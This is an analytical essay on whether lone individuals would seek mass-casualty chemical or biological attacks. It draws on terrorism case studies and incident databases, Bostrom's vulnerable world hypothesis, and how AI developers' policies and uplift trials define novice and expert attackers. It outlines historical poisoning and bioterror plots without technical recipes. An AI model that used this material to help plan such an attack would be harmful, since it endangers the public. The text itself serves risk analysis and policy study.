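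He gave several reasons for the change. Long conflicts had made fighters more brutal, and squeamish members had dropped out. Attacks had become so common that it took more deaths to make the news. Ethnic hatred and religious fanaticism had replaced political programmes in many groups. Access to better weapons played little part in his explanation.

Jenkins warned against extrapolating the trend, and he was right to. Another tenfold increase would have meant tens of thousands of deaths in a single attack, but September 11 is still the deadliest terrorist attack on record. Jenkins also noted that even the most fanatical groups argued about whether particular kinds of killing would hurt their cause.

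In the same chapter, Jenkins criticized how analysts think about such attacks. They used to start from an enemy's intentions and capabilities. After 2001 they more often started from a vulnerable target, such as a port or a water supply, and imagined a terrorist who would attack it. Jenkins thought this was useful for planning a response, but he noted that such a scenario could come to seem possible, then probable, then imminent without any new evidence about terrorists. When analysts instead had to plan an attack from the terrorists' point of view, they found many of the scenarios less attractive.

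### The case studies in *Toxic Terror*

Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, argued in *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996) that the Tokyo attack had weakened a long-standing psychological taboo and might have changed terrorists' attitudes. He then edited *Toxic Terror* (2000), in which he and other researchers used interviews and court records as well as press reports to reconstruct 12 supposed cases of chemical or biological terrorism between 1946 and 1998. They found little evidence for some stories that other writers had repeated for years.

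The people in the better-supported cases wanted very different things:

- In 1946 a group of Holocaust survivors planned to poison the water of German cities and kill six million people in revenge. The plan failed, and members instead poisoned the bread of SS prisoners at a camp near Nuremberg. More than 2,000 prisoners fell ill, but there were no confirmed deaths.
- In 1972 two college students in Chicago formed a group called R.I.S.E., which planned to wipe out most of humanity with disease and repopulate the world with its own members. Recruits went to the police, and the two founders fled to Cuba.
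- In 1974 Muharem Kurbegovic, known as the Alphabet Bomber, killed three people with a bomb at Los Angeles airport and threatened to use nerve gas. His grievances had begun when the authorities refused him a permit for a dance hall.
- In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in an Oregon town to keep voters at home during a county election. They made 751 people ill and killed nobody.

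R.I.S.E. is the most important of these for the argument about individuals. Its founders wanted nearly everyone dead, partly for ecological reasons. They closely resemble the "eco-fanatic" whom Rees imagined forty years later, and they show that such people exist. But they also recruited helpers, who informed on them. By then, the founders had scaled down their plans from the whole world to the area around Chicago.

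The Rajneesh followers, who had the most success with a biological agent, did not want to kill anyone. Tucker found that the groups most drawn to these weapons tended to have charismatic leaders, a sense of persecution and no outside supporters whom an atrocity might offend. Aum fits this description well. A lone attacker also has no outside supporters to lose, but has no charismatic leader to motivate them.

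### Counting the cases

Twelve case studies cannot show how common each motive is. For that, researchers have built databases of incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Staff at START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, compile several of these from public sources.

In *An Army of One*, Ackerman and Pinson (2014) used two of these databases to compare formal organisations with lone actors and small independent cells. They mention the fear of "super-empowered individuals" as a reason for the study. They found that lone actors and cells had made fewer attempts than organisations, and that these attempts were cruder and smaller in scale. Lone actors and cells also acted less often for collective causes such as religion or nationalism and more often out of narrow or purely personal concerns.

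START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors* summarises a talk in which Pinson discussed a sample of 458 cases from 1990 to 2011. Lone actors and cells accounted for 14% of the perpetrators. Religious organisations were behind 56% of the events involving a formal group, whereas the share for lone actors and cells was between 14% and 18%. Pinson said that lone actors "hardly demonstrate the behavior of the super-empowered individual of our nightmares."

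She also reported that 51% of the events involving lone actors and cells ended in an attack, against 42% for organisations. This could mean that people working alone are more likely to carry out their plans. It could also mean that their unfinished plans are harder to find, because someone who considers an attack and gives up usually leaves no trace.

*Foundational Datasets* (Binder 2025), which has the newest counts, covers 593 ideologically motivated events between 1990 and 2024, including 284 attacks or attempted attacks. These killed at least 546 people, or about 16 a year worldwide. More than four-fifths of the attacks used chemicals, and 28 used a biological agent. Since 2011 every biological attack has used a toxin, a poison that cannot spread from one person to another. Events have generally become rarer since about 2000, so the weakened taboo Tucker described did not lead to a lasting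 wave of imitation.

Binder also describes 541 identified people, including ordinary criminals, who used or tried to get such weapons between 1932 and 2024. The motives of those who acted alone differ sharply from the motives of those who did not.

| Motive | Alone | In a small cell | In a formal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 136 | 36 | 6 |
| Islamist | 11 | 42 | 115 |
| Right-wing | 12 | 13 | 31 |
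| Cult | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| Other known motives | 4 | 0 | 62 |
| Unknown | 21 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 184 | 97 | 260 |

About three-quarters of the people who acted alone had criminal motives, compared with 2% of those in formal groups. Only 27 are known to have had an ideological motive. More than a third of the people in the database operated in the United States, probably because American courts publish more, so the true numbers must be higher.

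The criminals were also the deadliest of those who acted alone. Twelve individuals killed five or more people each, 203 in all, and every one of them had a criminal motive. Only one is known to have had an advanced education. Many criminal attackers attacked the public to hurt an employer or a business rival. Binder points out that some large death tolls were unintended and resulted from ignorance or indifference, which is closer to recklessness than to the hatred of humanity that Rees imagined. But "criminal" here means only that an attacker had no ideology, so the category could also include a few people who wanted to kill as many strangers as they could.

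### The four assumptions

The supply assumption holds up in a weak form. Asahara, the founders of R.I.S.E. and the survivors who planned to poison German cities all wanted, at least for a time, to kill on an enormous scale. Researchers have found strikingly few such people, and all of them sought accomplices. NDU Press (2018) reports that many of the 517 cases known by then may have been attempts at mass destruction, but that either the intentions or the casualties are in doubt in every case that might count as a success. This evidence is consistent with a rate of one such person in ten million, or one in a hundred million.

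Evidence about the switching assumption is mixed. Aum's leaders moved from strangling a man to spraying a city, and Danzig and colleagues found no sign that anyone resisted the change of weapon. But most terrorists never try such a change. *Going Viral*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, counts 38 biological events among more than 200,000 terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2019.

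Binder's figures on abandoned plots are more informative because they cover people who had already considered an unconventional weapon. Attackers are known to have abandoned 32 such plots, and in 12 cases they then planned a conventional attack. One Islamic State cell in Sydney gave up a chemical plot in 2017, tried to bomb an aircraft, failed and went back to chemicals. Such attackers seem to use whatever they think will work, as Hammes expected, so some would probably choose disease if it became easier than bombs.

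The persistence assumption is true of Aum, which worked on these weapons for about five years. It had full-time staff, a leader who gave orders and a record of killing people who tried to leave. Somebody working alone has none of these. Kaczynski kept going for 17 years, but each bomb gave him a result. A biological project might produce nothing for months. Ivins needed little persistence because he already had the skills. The databases cannot show what share of lone plotters give up.

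The assumption that attackers' motives are fixed is wrong. Aum began as a yoga group and turned to mass murder in about ten years, partly because it lost an election. Jenkins had to revise his maxim during his own career. Binder found that surges in attacks came from particular movements, first Aum and later al-Qaeda in Iraq and Islamic State, and ended when those movements declined or lost interest. Motives can therefore become less dangerous as well as more dangerous, and neither change has depended much on technology.

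### What a record of scarcity can show

This evidence comes from a time when very few people could have killed thousands with a biological weapon, so it may not show what people would do if many could. Past forecasts give no reason to assume the worst. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior American figures predicted a mass-casualty attack with such weapons within five or ten years, and no such attack followed. As with Rees's bet, though, the absence of an attack doesn't show whether attackers lacked the ability or the desire.

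Ackerman and Pinson found that lone actors largely fit their ambitions to their abilities. Lone actors may have modest aims by nature, in which case better tools would change little, or they may want more and settle for what they can manage. In *Gauging the Threat* (2013), Ackerman and Pinson had already suggested that lone attackers might become the biggest threat as technology makes such weapons easier to get.

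Pinker got around the problem by looking at attacks that anybody could carry out, and the same approach works for poison. Simple poisons are available almost everywhere, yet Binder's database, which covers about 90 years, lists only 12 individuals who killed five or more people with CBRN weapons. Some poisoners must have escaped notice, but very few people can have wanted to kill this way.

This is real evidence that there are not many willing killers. It is weaker evidence about the rare person who wants millions of deaths. Poison would be useless for that purpose, so such a person would have had no reason to try it. The founders of R.I.S.E. had no easy weapon that matched their aims. Nobody knows how many people have had the same idea since and dropped it because it seemed impossible.

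## Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world and the few who would destroy it

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, makes an argument meant to work without knowing what attackers want. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and a technology can't be uninvented once it has been drawn.

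His hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. That is, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first becomes much better at policing and international cooperation. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

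### Easy nukes

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world with different physics, in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and some glass.

In Bostrom's imagined history, Szilard can't keep the secret, because he has to explain the danger to persuade his colleagues not to publish. If the government bans nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists wonder why, and some work it out. The authorities can confiscate glass and batteries, but some people hide theirs. Bostrom expects "nihilists, extortionists, revanchists" and people who are merely curious to destroy many cities. In his optimistic version, the survivors live without electricity or glass, under strict surveillance.

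The story is a good reminder that physics, more than policy, has kept nuclear weapons away from individuals, but it isn't evidence that a weapon that easy to make remains to be discovered.

A technology can be harder to use than that and still be a black ball if it is destructive enough. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years, because a single success would be enough to destroy it.

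### The apocalyptic residual

Bostrom calls the present state of the world the "semi-anarchic default condition". It has three features:

- Governments have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
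- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, but a few would destroy civilisation "even at high cost to themselves". Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

The first and third features make the lone attacker a problem. The second matters more for other dangers in the paper, such as a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first.

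Bostrom argues that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, whether from hatred, nihilism, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity, so a population of billions is likely to include some who do. He finds it plausible, though he gives no data, that more than one person in a million has such a motive and would not be deterred by any punishment. Today that would mean over 8,000 people.

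Joy worried about particular technologies and described two attackers, so a reader could question whether their grievances would have led them to spread disease. Bostrom's argument covers any technology and any motive, because it depends on whether somebody destroys a city, not on why.

However, Bostrom defines the residual as people who would use the weapon if they had it, so his definition already includes the switching assumption. An easy weapon also makes persistence unnecessary. He supports the remaining assumption, about supply, only by appealing to the diversity of human character. He allows that motives can change, but he expects them to get worse, because after one such attack everybody would know that it could be done.

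The definition also covers people with very different aims. An extortionist might destroy one city to frighten others into paying, and hundreds of such crimes would add up to devastation, but he has no reason to release a disease that kills everyone, including himself. So one in a million might be a reasonable guess for the share of people who would destroy a city, but far too high for the share who would end the world.

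Bostrom thinks the exact size of the residual matters little. He estimates that halving it would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a future weapon will be. He suggests that a weapon able to kill at least a million people might be roughly as likely to kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The table below shows how many successful attackers it would take to kill 15% of eight billion people in each case, assuming no overlap among their victims.

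| Deaths per attacker | Attackers needed | As a share of the world's population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | 1 in 7 million |
| 10 million | 120 | 1 in 67 million |
| 100 million | 12 | 1 in 670 million |
| 1 billion | 2 | 1 in 4 billion |
| Everyone | 1 | 1 in 8 billion |

Bostrom is right that modest changes in the residual hardly matter. A residual of 8,000 people is large enough in all five cases, and so is one of 4,000. But an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a hundred or a thousand matters a great deal. If the true share is one in a hundred million, there are 80 such people, which is enough in three of the five cases. If it is one in a billion, there are eight, which is enough in two.

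### Moore's Law of Mad Science

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, had earlier made a similar point in a joke based on Moore's law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling. In Yudkowsky's version, quoted in Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?*, "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point" every 18 months. Bostrom's paper does not cite Yudkowsky, Joy or Rees.

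Taken literally, the saying implies that the number of dangerous people grows very fast. If IQ scores follow a normal curve with the usual average of 100 and standard deviation of 15, and the threshold starts at 160, about 250,000 of today's eight billion people are above it. After 22.5 years the threshold falls to 145, and about 11 million people are above it. After another 22.5 years it falls to 130, and about 180 million are above it.

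The danger in Yudkowsky's joke grows steadily, while Bostrom's black ball could come as a surprise. Both concern what people are able to do, and the joke is frightening only if at least one of the 180 million people wants to destroy the world.

The saying also treats intelligence as the main obstacle. A 2015 commenter on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, objected that resourcefulness matters more, and that people can look up how a nuclear bomb works but can't get the materials. Some writers on biology made Yudkowsky's claim seriously. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) quotes a 2008 article that imagined "practically anybody with an average IQ" creating new organisms in a garage. The 2014 paper treats the idea that amateur biology would equip terrorists as a myth.

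### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. The first is to stop developing technology, which he thinks is unrealistic and would be a catastrophe, although he favours delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The second is to change people's motives, but that might fail if even one willing person remained. The third is extremely effective preventive policing, which he thinks is needed because deterrence doesn't work on people who will accept any consequence. The fourth is strong global governance, so that no country becomes a refuge for attackers.

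To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones transmit continuously. AI software looks for suspicious activity and alerts a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

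He says the Orwellian name is intentional, and he does not judge whether such a system would be desirable overall. He suggests starting with smaller measures, such as requiring background checks in some laboratories and having only a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. But he warns that these would cover only some of the dangers. A discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, so he also considers building the full system in advance and keeping it on standby.

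The obvious objection to universal surveillance is that somebody will misuse it. Bostrom quotes Julian Sanchez, a writer on surveillance, who warned that a network of home cameras would be hard to dismantle and dangerous in the wrong hands. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes a scenario in which a government introduces universal surveillance after a major attack to keep people safe, and authoritarians later take it over. Some scholars count a permanent world dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, so surveillance could cause a disaster comparable to the one it was meant to prevent.

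Bostrom replies that a careful system built in calm times might forestall a worse one built in a panic. He also suggests the system could require several independent parties to agree before anyone used it. This is sensible, but it would have to withstand a government that controls all the parties, and Bostrom admits he doesn't know how likely it is to work.

Surveillance would also flag innocent people. Bostrom thinks that after several cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If there were 80 plotters among eight billion people, a test that wrongly flagged one person in a thousand would flag eight million, or 100,000 for each plotter. Watching what people do should be more accurate than guessing what they might do, but the error rate would still have to be extremely low. Universal surveillance might also enlarge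 the residual by giving people like Kaczynski a new reason to hate their society.

### Who might want to end the world

Several writers have tried to describe the people whom Bostrom leaves undefined. In *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016), the philosopher Émile Torres, who earlier published as Phil Torres, complained that scholars had studied the weapons and neglected the people. Torres asks readers to imagine a world A, where almost everybody has access to many weapons that could destroy the world, and a world B, where there is only one such weapon and a quarter of the population can get it. World A is the better place to live, even though more people there can get such weapons, if none of them would ever use one and some people in world B would.

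Torres's first list of possible destroyers, in IEET's *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology* (2016), began with artificial intelligence, which might be hostile or simply indifferent to people. According to *Who shapes global risk*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, two papers that Torres published in 2018 tried to catalogue everybody who might destroy the world, on purpose or by accident. Torres sorted the human agents with such a wish into four kinds:

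- apocalyptic terrorists, who believe the world must end so that a better one can begin
- ecoterrorists, who want to save nature from people
- misguided moral actors, who conclude from an ethical theory that ending life would be a kindness
- idiosyncratic actors, whose reasons are private.

The first three types have beliefs that investigators can look for. The fourth is close to a catch-all and would include a lone attacker with a personal grievance. The classification shows that people could want human extinction for several reasons, but it can't show how many people do.

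Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman, who both study terrorism, start from the same argument as Bostrom, that a few of the world's eight billion people will almost certainly want to wipe out humanity. But they also give a reason for optimism. Causing extinction is currently much harder for one person than for several, and while an individual can act on any private delusion, members of a group usually need a shared reason, which few ideologies supply.

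Kallenborn and Ackerman find three plausible candidates, which closely match Torres's first three kinds. The first is the belief that destruction will bring a better world, which Aum Shinrikyo held. The second is extreme environmentalism, for which they cite a 1989 appeal in the Earth First! Journal for research on a virus that would eliminate only humans, and the Finnish activist Pentti Linkola, who said he would sacrifice himself if it meant millions would die. The third is strong negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters above all. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this could justify a "benevolent world-exploder", but Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted the view.

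Motive also limits the choice of weapon. The founders of R.I.S.E. wanted to repopulate the Earth themselves, so a method that left it uninhabitable would have been useless to them. People who want to save nature would object to nuclear war for a similar reason.

Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term. A direct attack would take extraordinary skill. Terrorists might more easily sabotage protection against some other disaster, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid, but that would matter only if an asteroid were coming. Their conclusion covers only extinction or the collapse of civilisation, not an attack that kills ten million people. They also accept that technology could let one person do the work of a group, which would remove the protection that comes from needing one.

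### A chain of steps

Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson approached the question from the side of ability, with the chain of steps in *Who Should We Fear More*. They assume that actors' power follows a power law, with many weak actors and a few very strong ones, and that the chance of completing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. In symbols:

Expected successes by actors of power x = f(x) × s(x)^n

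Here f(x) is the number of actors with power x, s(x) is each actor's chance of completing one step, and n is the number of steps. As an invented example, suppose a million weak actors complete each step 10% of the time, and ten powerful ones complete it 90% of the time.

| Steps | Successes by weak actors | Successes by powerful actors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 1 | 5.3 |
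| 8 | 0.01 | 4.3 |

Each additional step cuts successes by 90% for weak actors, such as amateurs, but by only 10% for powerful actors, such as governments. The most likely culprit is a weak actor when there are five or fewer steps and a powerful one when there are six or more. A safeguard that adds a step therefore works well against individuals but poorly against states.

The formula has no term for motive, so using it amounts to assuming that weak and powerful actors are equally likely to try. Suppose instead that only one of a million weak actors tries, and one of ten powerful actors. The powerful attacker is then more likely to be the culprit, however short the chain is. So the ranking depends on who wants to attack as well as on how hard an attack is.

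*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) reports no evidence that any state weapons programme has directly tried to develop a weapon that threatens humanity's survival, but argues that deterrence could give an insecure state a reason to do so. Powerful organisations can also cause a catastrophe without wanting one. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023), Torres discusses Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", which shifts attention to whoever would bear most responsibility for a disaster. Torres argues that researchers should study these agents together with the people who want to end the world.

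The hardest step in an attack does most to limit who can carry it out. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that testing whether a new organism will spread in the real world is vastly harder than the other steps in creating a new global disease. On his view, only well-funded programmes that intend harm could create one, and neither biotechnology nor AI makes the testing much easier. He would rather have intelligence agencies look for such programmes than have regulators restrict large numbers of biologists. If Montague is right, most of Bostrom's "residual", the few who would destroy civilization, could not create such a disease. But his estimate that testing is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps comes from a model, which he offers because there are no good data.

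### How few is too few to count?

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in an interview for worrying about rare individuals because, as biotechnology spreads, the pool of people who might include somebody with "omnicidal tendencies" becomes thousands or millions of times larger. David Thorstad, also a philosopher, quotes the interview in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023) and objects that researchers have found very few people who want to kill everyone. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* adds that those who have the motive rarely have the expertise.

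Ord is right about the pool, but a larger pool may still contain nobody dangerous. Suppose one person in a hundred million would use a doomsday weapon, and the number of people able to make one grows from 10,000 to ten million. The expected number of attackers rises a thousandfold, from 0.0001 to 0.1, but there is still about a 90% chance that there are none. If the share is instead one in a million, the larger pool contains about ten attackers. Thorstad and Ord could therefore reach very different conclusions about the danger just by disagreeing about this share.

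*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* gives the usual reply to Thorstad, that limited technology has kept attacks rare. Even if that is true, it is not positive evidence that more people would attack if they had the technology.

Past cases can't establish what share of people want to end the world, because the share is too small. If researchers examined N people and found nobody who wanted to, they could be 95% confident only that the share was below about 3/N, which comes from solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 for a small share p. To rule out a share of one in a hundred million with that confidence, they would have to examine about 300 million people and judge each one's intentions correctly. A survey would not help, because if one person in a thousand ticked the wrong box or answered as a joke, false answers would outnumber true ones by 100,000 to one at that share.

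Researchers could instead divide the number of known cases by the number of people who might have become one. Suppose they accept three cases: Asahara and the two founders of R.I.S.E. Roughly 12 billion people have been alive since 1950, so the share would be one in four billion. But that assumes historians know about every case. If they know about one in a hundred, the share is one in 40 million, and if one in a thousand, one in four million. Chance adds further uncertainty, because a true average anywhere from about 0.6 to 9 could plausibly produce three known cases.

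The estimated share also depends on whom researchers count. Eric Harris, one of the two gunmen at Columbine High School in 1999, wrote in his journal that he wanted to kill all of humanity, but he attacked his own school. Counting everyone who has written something similar would make the share much larger, but most of them presumably would not have done it.

Even a complete list of past cases would miss part of Bostrom's residual, because people who would use an easy weapon but would never spend years trying to make a difficult one have probably left no record.

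## The unskilled attacker in AI safety rules and tests

Nobody knows who belongs to Bostrom's residual, so legislators and AI companies can hardly write rules about those people. They can more easily write rules about how much a person must already know before an AI system's help becomes dangerous. Several governments and companies have done so since 2023, and most of their rules describe the attacker by what that person cannot do alone.

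### A Senate hearing and a presidential order

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned a US Senate subcommittee about biological weapons. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, described a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. The study found that AI systems could supply some of this knowledge, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that they would supply all of it within two to three years, which he thought could "greatly widen the range of actors with the technical capability" for a large-scale attack.

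Premise 4 of the argument about single attackers is that technology is making the ability to cause mass destruction common. Amodei called the people who might misuse AI "bad actors" and did not estimate how many there were. He proposed securing chips and AI models against theft, testing new models before release, and funding research on how to test them. These proposals all restrict access to the technology or measure what it can do.

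The description of the attackers as unskilled came from a reporter, not from his written testimony. The reporter wrote in The Star's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) that AI could help "otherwise unskilled malevolent actors".

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 three months later. It required developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the government about their safety tests. A model could fall within the order's scope by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to CBRN weapons, and almost everyone is a non-expert in this sense. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but by then companies had adopted narrower definitions of their own.

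### How each document defines the attacker

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The October 2024 version set a threshold for AI that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained that such a model "could greatly increase the number of actors" able to cause this sort of damage. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It keeps the phrase about basic backgrounds, giving an undergraduate STEM degree as the example, but covers only chemical and biological weapons.

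OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the second version, released in April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives meaningful help to "novice" actors in creating a known threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a "basic relevant technical background".

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The risks it covers include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which is close to Biden's wording but limited to people who mean harm. The code also covers accidents, and so includes something like Rees's bioerror.

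California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. One such risk is a model "providing expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon. The law defines this risk by the help the model gives, regardless of who receives it.

| Document | Skill assumed | Number of people | Harm threshold | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's testimony, 2023 | Not stated | A wider "range of actors" | A "large-scale biological attack" | "Bad actors" |
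| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | "Non-experts" | Not stated | "Serious risk" to security or public health | Not stated |
| OpenAI, "High", 2025 | "Basic relevant technical background" | Not stated | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not stated |
| OpenAI, "Critical", 2025 | "An expert" | One is enough | As above | Not stated |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | No number | "Malicious actors" |
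| SB 53, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons, 2026 | "Basic technical backgrounds" | "Individuals or groups" | "Catastrophic damages", no number | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons, 2026 | A team with recent PhDs | A "well-resourced team" | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Not stated |

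The companies' novice knows much more than Biden's non-expert, so fewer people fit the description. Righetti's model included about 20 million people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering. If one person in ten million wants mass death, that group contains two such people, while the whole world contains 800. A company that protects its model only against graduates therefore considers a small part of the population that Joy and Rees feared, though presumably the part most likely to succeed.

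The harm thresholds differ even more. The Tokyo subway attack would probably meet California's, because it killed 14 people and seriously injured dozens more. The anthrax letters would not, because they caused only 22 cases of disease. All the attacks by cults or individuals described so far did far less harm than COVID-19. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, for things like threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and addresses California's definition in separate documents.

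These rules also differ in what they compare AI with. OpenAI measures help against the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. SB 53 excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. A fixed date prevents every new model from looking harmless because it is only slightly more helpful than the last one. But a company's threshold and an experiment run today may then measure different things, because the experiment's control group uses today's internet.

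Only the EU code has much about motive. It lists the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse a model among the sources of risk that a developer should consider. It gives no method for estimating any of these, and a developer who tried would face the same lack of evidence as Bostrom.

### Thresholds for novices and for experts

Anthropic calls its two weapon thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. CB-1 concerns known weapons and people with a basic technical background. CB-2 concerns new weapons and whether a model can replace a kind of expert who is very hard to recruit.

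For CB-2, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. Without AI, the team would have to recruit one of a few hundred world-class specialists to design a new weapon and get it to work. A model crosses the threshold if the team could carry out the whole project with the model instead of the specialist.

Crossing CB-1 mainly increases the number of people who could carry out an attack. Crossing CB-2 adds far fewer people but lets them do more damage, because nobody would have a vaccine or treatment ready for a new agent. The motives would also differ, because a team of scientists needs a shared purpose, which rules out most of the motives in Binder's table of people who acted alone. Aum Shinrikyo came close to being such a team, with the money and some trained scientists, but it lacked the world-class specialist.

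Anthropic has changed its definition of the second attacker. In March 2025 it added a threshold for AI that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs", according to Anthropic (2026). In the current policy, the second attacker is a well-resourced team that does not have to belong to a state. A footnote specifies teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors". Anthropic is therefore making a judgement about who might attack, based on their budgets and academic degrees.

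OpenAI distinguishes novices from experts in much the same way. Its "Critical" level applies when a model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when a model connected to laboratory equipment can make a biological threat without human intervention. In the second case, the attacker's skill no longer matters, and motive would be almost the only limit on attacks.

### Where the newest models stand

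Anthropic first applied its stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It called this a precaution, saying it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic STEM backgrounds "if they were to try" to develop such weapons. That condition is typical of the whole approach, which estimates what would happen after somebody has decided to attack.

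The date fits the forecast Amodei gave the Senate, which covered mid-2025 to mid-2026. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he judged that models were probably nearing the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a STEM degree outside biology through the whole process. His forecast was therefore roughly right about models' knowledge, although the laboratory evidence is less clear.

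Anthropic now treats its strongest models as having crossed CB-1, and the difficult decisions are about CB-2. In June 2026 it decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*). It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Both can be true because a model can greatly help a team without replacing the member with the rarest skills. Anthropic had revised the CB-2 threshold on 26 May, saying it wanted to match the danger more closely. The timing makes it harder for outsiders to compare the June decision with earlier ones.

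Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports the same result, that the model reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, and shared several weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. In November Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November decision. His *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model on two scientific problems, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth metals. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have done the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility,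 and the model often misjudged how new an idea was or which technical details mattered.

These figures are estimates by participants and graders, and nobody can check them against a group that worked without the model. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had not made clear what number would have crossed the threshold, and doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the previous model, points to the heavy dependence on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. This is a practical problem for Anthropic, which released three such models between early September and mid-November.

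Organisations must apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2. The public version, Claude Fable 5.2, is the same underlying model with added protections in biology and cybersecurity (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### What the trials found

Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other available help. The obvious way to measure it is to give some people AI and others only the internet, and compare their results.

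Anthropic ran a human uplift trial in 2025 using a written task. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of key steps. The institute listed no such trial for six other developers. One of them, OpenAI, had run a trial on the older GPT-4 in 2024 and found no statistically significant benefit.

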